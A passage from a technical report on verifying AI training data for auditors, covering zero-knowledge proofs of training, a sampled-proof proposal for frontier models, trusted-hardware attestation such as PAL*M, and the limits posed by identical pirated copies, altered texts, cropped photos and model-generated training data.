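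The developer does far more of the work. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that the proof has to replace a graphics processor's fast, low-precision arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic modulo a prime and account for every intermediate value. Proving one LoRA update of a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and fits on one processor only because the program handles one layer at a time.

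Early systems could handle only small models. In 2023, Garg and colleagues produced proofs of training for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in machine learning. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it describes as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) combined the proofs for all updates into a single 1.36-megabyte file. Checking the file takes about a tenth of a second, however long the training run was. But proving one update on 16 images takes 22 minutes, so proving one pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take 48 days.

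More recent systems prove the fine-tuning of much larger models. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties the proof to a committed list of data and a policy on which records the developer may use. If the developer swaps in a record that the policy doesn't allow, the proof fails.

| Update | Time to prove it |
|---|---|
| Network with 10 million parameters (*zkDL*) | Under 1 second |
| Image classifier with 10 million parameters, 16 images (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | 22 minutes |
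| LoRA on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, one graphics processor (Xia and colleagues) | 2 to 4 minutes |
| LoRA on 2,048 tokens, two to four graphics processors (*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*) | 17 to 31 seconds |

The networks, hardware and security levels differ, so the times are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a company could prove a small fine-tuning run. If it trained its tool for ranking job applicants on 20,000 CVs, with 16 per update and three passes, the run would take 3,750 updates. At 17 to 31 seconds each, the proofs would take about 18 to 33 hours, provided that a batch of 16 CVs is no harder to prove than the published example. These systems are too slow for pretraining, since the 2-to-4-minute proofs took about a thousand times as long as the updates themselves.

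A zero-knowledge proof of training may still reveal the training method, because the public checking program usually contains it, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes. A developer may object to revealing a trade secret, but revealing the method lets an auditor see whether the program decodes disguised tokens.

An auditor should also check what a "proof of training" proves. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses the term for a proof that a committed model reaches a certain loss on text the auditor chooses. The proof takes only 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters because it leaves out the training updates. It shows how well the model performs on that text, but not which data the model was trained on.

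### A proposal for frontier models

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to make such proofs affordable for pretraining. The developer would prove only randomly chosen parts of the run:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure.
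2. At every update, it commits to six sets of intermediate values in each layer.
3. A device owned by the auditor taps the network between the developer's servers and hashes the traffic.
4. The auditor picks an update and some random entries in its matrices.
5. The developer reruns the update from stored weights, then uses a zkVM to prove that those entries are correct and agree with the commitments and the traffic.

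The tap provides evidence that does not come from the developer. Without it, the developer could commit to the intermediate values of a training run that never happened. Network cards that sign their own reports could replace the tap, but the auditor would then have to trust the cards' maker and software.

The zkVM would check the rounded arithmetic that the processors performed. This rules out the shortcut with a random vector, because *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* round differently even when *C* is right. The auditor checks individual entries instead. If at least 1% of a matrix is wrong, the probability that 4,605 random entries all pass is at most 0.99^4,605, or about 10⁻²⁰. That figure applies only to an update the auditor has picked.

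The plan requires processors that give bit-for-bit repeatable results and a tap that can hash at least 400 gigabits per second. The tap can't capture traffic between processors in the same server. The developer must also store the weights after every update. For a model with 405 billion parameters, each copy takes 810 gigabytes, so 100 updates take 81 terabytes.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model of that size, and that a proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months. Nobody has built such a system. Their figures also imply that proving one complete update would take 1,024 graphics processors about seven hours, so most checks would have to cover only part of an update. The checks would almost certainly miss a single novel in a run of a million updates.

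They list 13 open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the step that computes gradients, for a full language model in the processors' own arithmetic. If this is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. The design also excludes reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts architectures, which use only some of a model's weights for each token, although many leading models depend on both.

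Hardware faults are another difficulty. In large training runs, processors occasionally give wrong results without warning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run of this size would have roughly 100 to 1,000 of these silent errors, and a developer could try to pass off false updates as such errors. *Training Witnesses* would have the same problem at that scale. If each error spoiled one update, replaying 1% of updates would expose between one and ten errors in an honest run, and the auditor would need some way to tell them from fraud.

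Other designs put less weight on zero-knowledge proofs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also collects evidence through network taps, but it relies primarily on rerunning samples on machines cut off from outside networks, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would record all traffic between a computing cluster and the outside world. This could help an auditor look for undeclared computing work, but other methods would be needed to check the raw evidence.

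### Training inside secure hardware

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip can sign a report, called an attestation, that identifies the program running there and the inputs it received. The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer but does not have to trust the developer.

In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built such a system for language models using an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. A protected program hashes the data and settings, trains the model and hashes the finished weights. The Intel processor then signs the hashes, and the resulting report includes evidence that the H100 was genuine and correctly configured. Because all training happens inside the protected environment, detecting a change doesn't depend on checking a random sample. Adding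 one novel to the data would change the data's hash, and altering the program to add it would change the program's hash.

Training usually reads records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash. The system therefore joins each record *d*ᵢ to its position *i* in the dataset, converts the result to a large number *h*(*d*ᵢ, *i*), and multiplies these numbers together:

dataset hash = *h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ, *n*) (mod a large prime).

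The product is the same whatever order training follows, but replacing a record or moving it to another position changes it.

Training GPT-2 on a collection of novels took just under seven hours. Hashing and attestation added 0.014% to the training time when the dataset fitted in protected memory and 5.6% when the program read it from disk. For fine-tuning models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, they added between 0.1% and 2.3%. The comparison runs also used Intel's protected mode, so these figures exclude the overhead of the protection itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that this overhead can be substantial for training because the hardware has to encrypt data on the way in and out.

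An auditor can't tell from one hash of the whole dataset whether the data includes a particular novel. But the developer could run a search program in the same environment, and the chip would sign the search result along with the dataset hash. If that hash matched the one from training, the auditor would know the search covered the training data. The novelist would get an exact answer without anyone else's text being exposed.

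The main weakness is physical access. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude attacks such as tapping the wires between processor and memory, and they leave information leaks through timing and similar effects to other defences. A developer who owns the machines could try both. Renting them from a cloud provider that the auditor also trusts would reduce the risk. The researchers ran their experiments on one graphics processor and leave training across many machines to future work.

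Developers with older graphics processors can protect only part of the training run. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system for private training in which a protected processor keeps the model and optimizer state while an ordinary graphics processor computes the gradients. The protected processor checks only a random sample of the gradients by recomputing them, so it can miss a single false update.

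Secure hardware can also let a customer check whether the model behind an API is the one a certificate describes. The chip signs a hash of the model that produced an answer, and the customer can compare that hash with the one from training. Attesting a session of 50 questions made it take 4% to 11% longer.

### Origin, copies and rewordings

A certificate covers the bytes that the developer committed to, but doesn't show where they came from. A pirated copy of a novel can be identical to a licensed one, in which case both have the same hash and the developer can label either as licensed. To establish a file's origin, the auditor needs evidence from outside the training run, such as a publisher's signature on the files it delivered. A zero-knowledge proof could show that every record has a valid signature without revealing the records. But unless the publisher signs a separate copy for each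 customer, a developer could use a signed file that someone else bought.

Exact lookups also miss altered copies. With windows of 32 tokens, changing every 32nd token alters every window. That takes about 4,060 changes in a novel of 130,000 tokens and preserves 97% of the text. Scanning errors, different quotation marks or another edition's spelling can also prevent many windows from matching, without intent to deceive. Shorter windows find more altered copies, but they also match phrases that appear in thousands of other books.

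Photographs are even harder to match. Face recognition developers crop and resize portraits before training, so the hash of a training record won't match the hash of Greg Peverill-Conti's original file. An auditor could crop and resize his file the same way, but if the developer had downloaded a smaller version from Flickr, the result would still differ in a few pixel values, and the hashes would be completely different.

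A search for near-copies has to examine the data, not just their hashes. The auditor could run the search on the training files or have the developer run an agreed search program in secure hardware. They would have to decide how similar a text or picture must be to count as a copy. Paraphrases and translations may share no long run of words with the original, so any threshold low enough to catch them will also flag unrelated works.

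Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest using a random sample to prove that a public classifier flags no more than a certain share of the data. Such a proof can set an upper limit on how much of the data belongs to a broad category, but it can't show that a single book is absent. If the classifier flagged none of 1,000 sampled records, up to about 0.3% of the dataset could still belong to the forbidden category, at 95% confidence. In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, that would be 30 billion tokens, or about 230,000 novels.

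A developer can also train a model on text generated by another model. If the earlier model was trained on the novel, its output may carry over the plot and style without repeating a passage. A certificate for the new model could then correctly show that the novel was absent from its training data. To trace the novel's influence, the auditor would also need a certificate for the earlier model.
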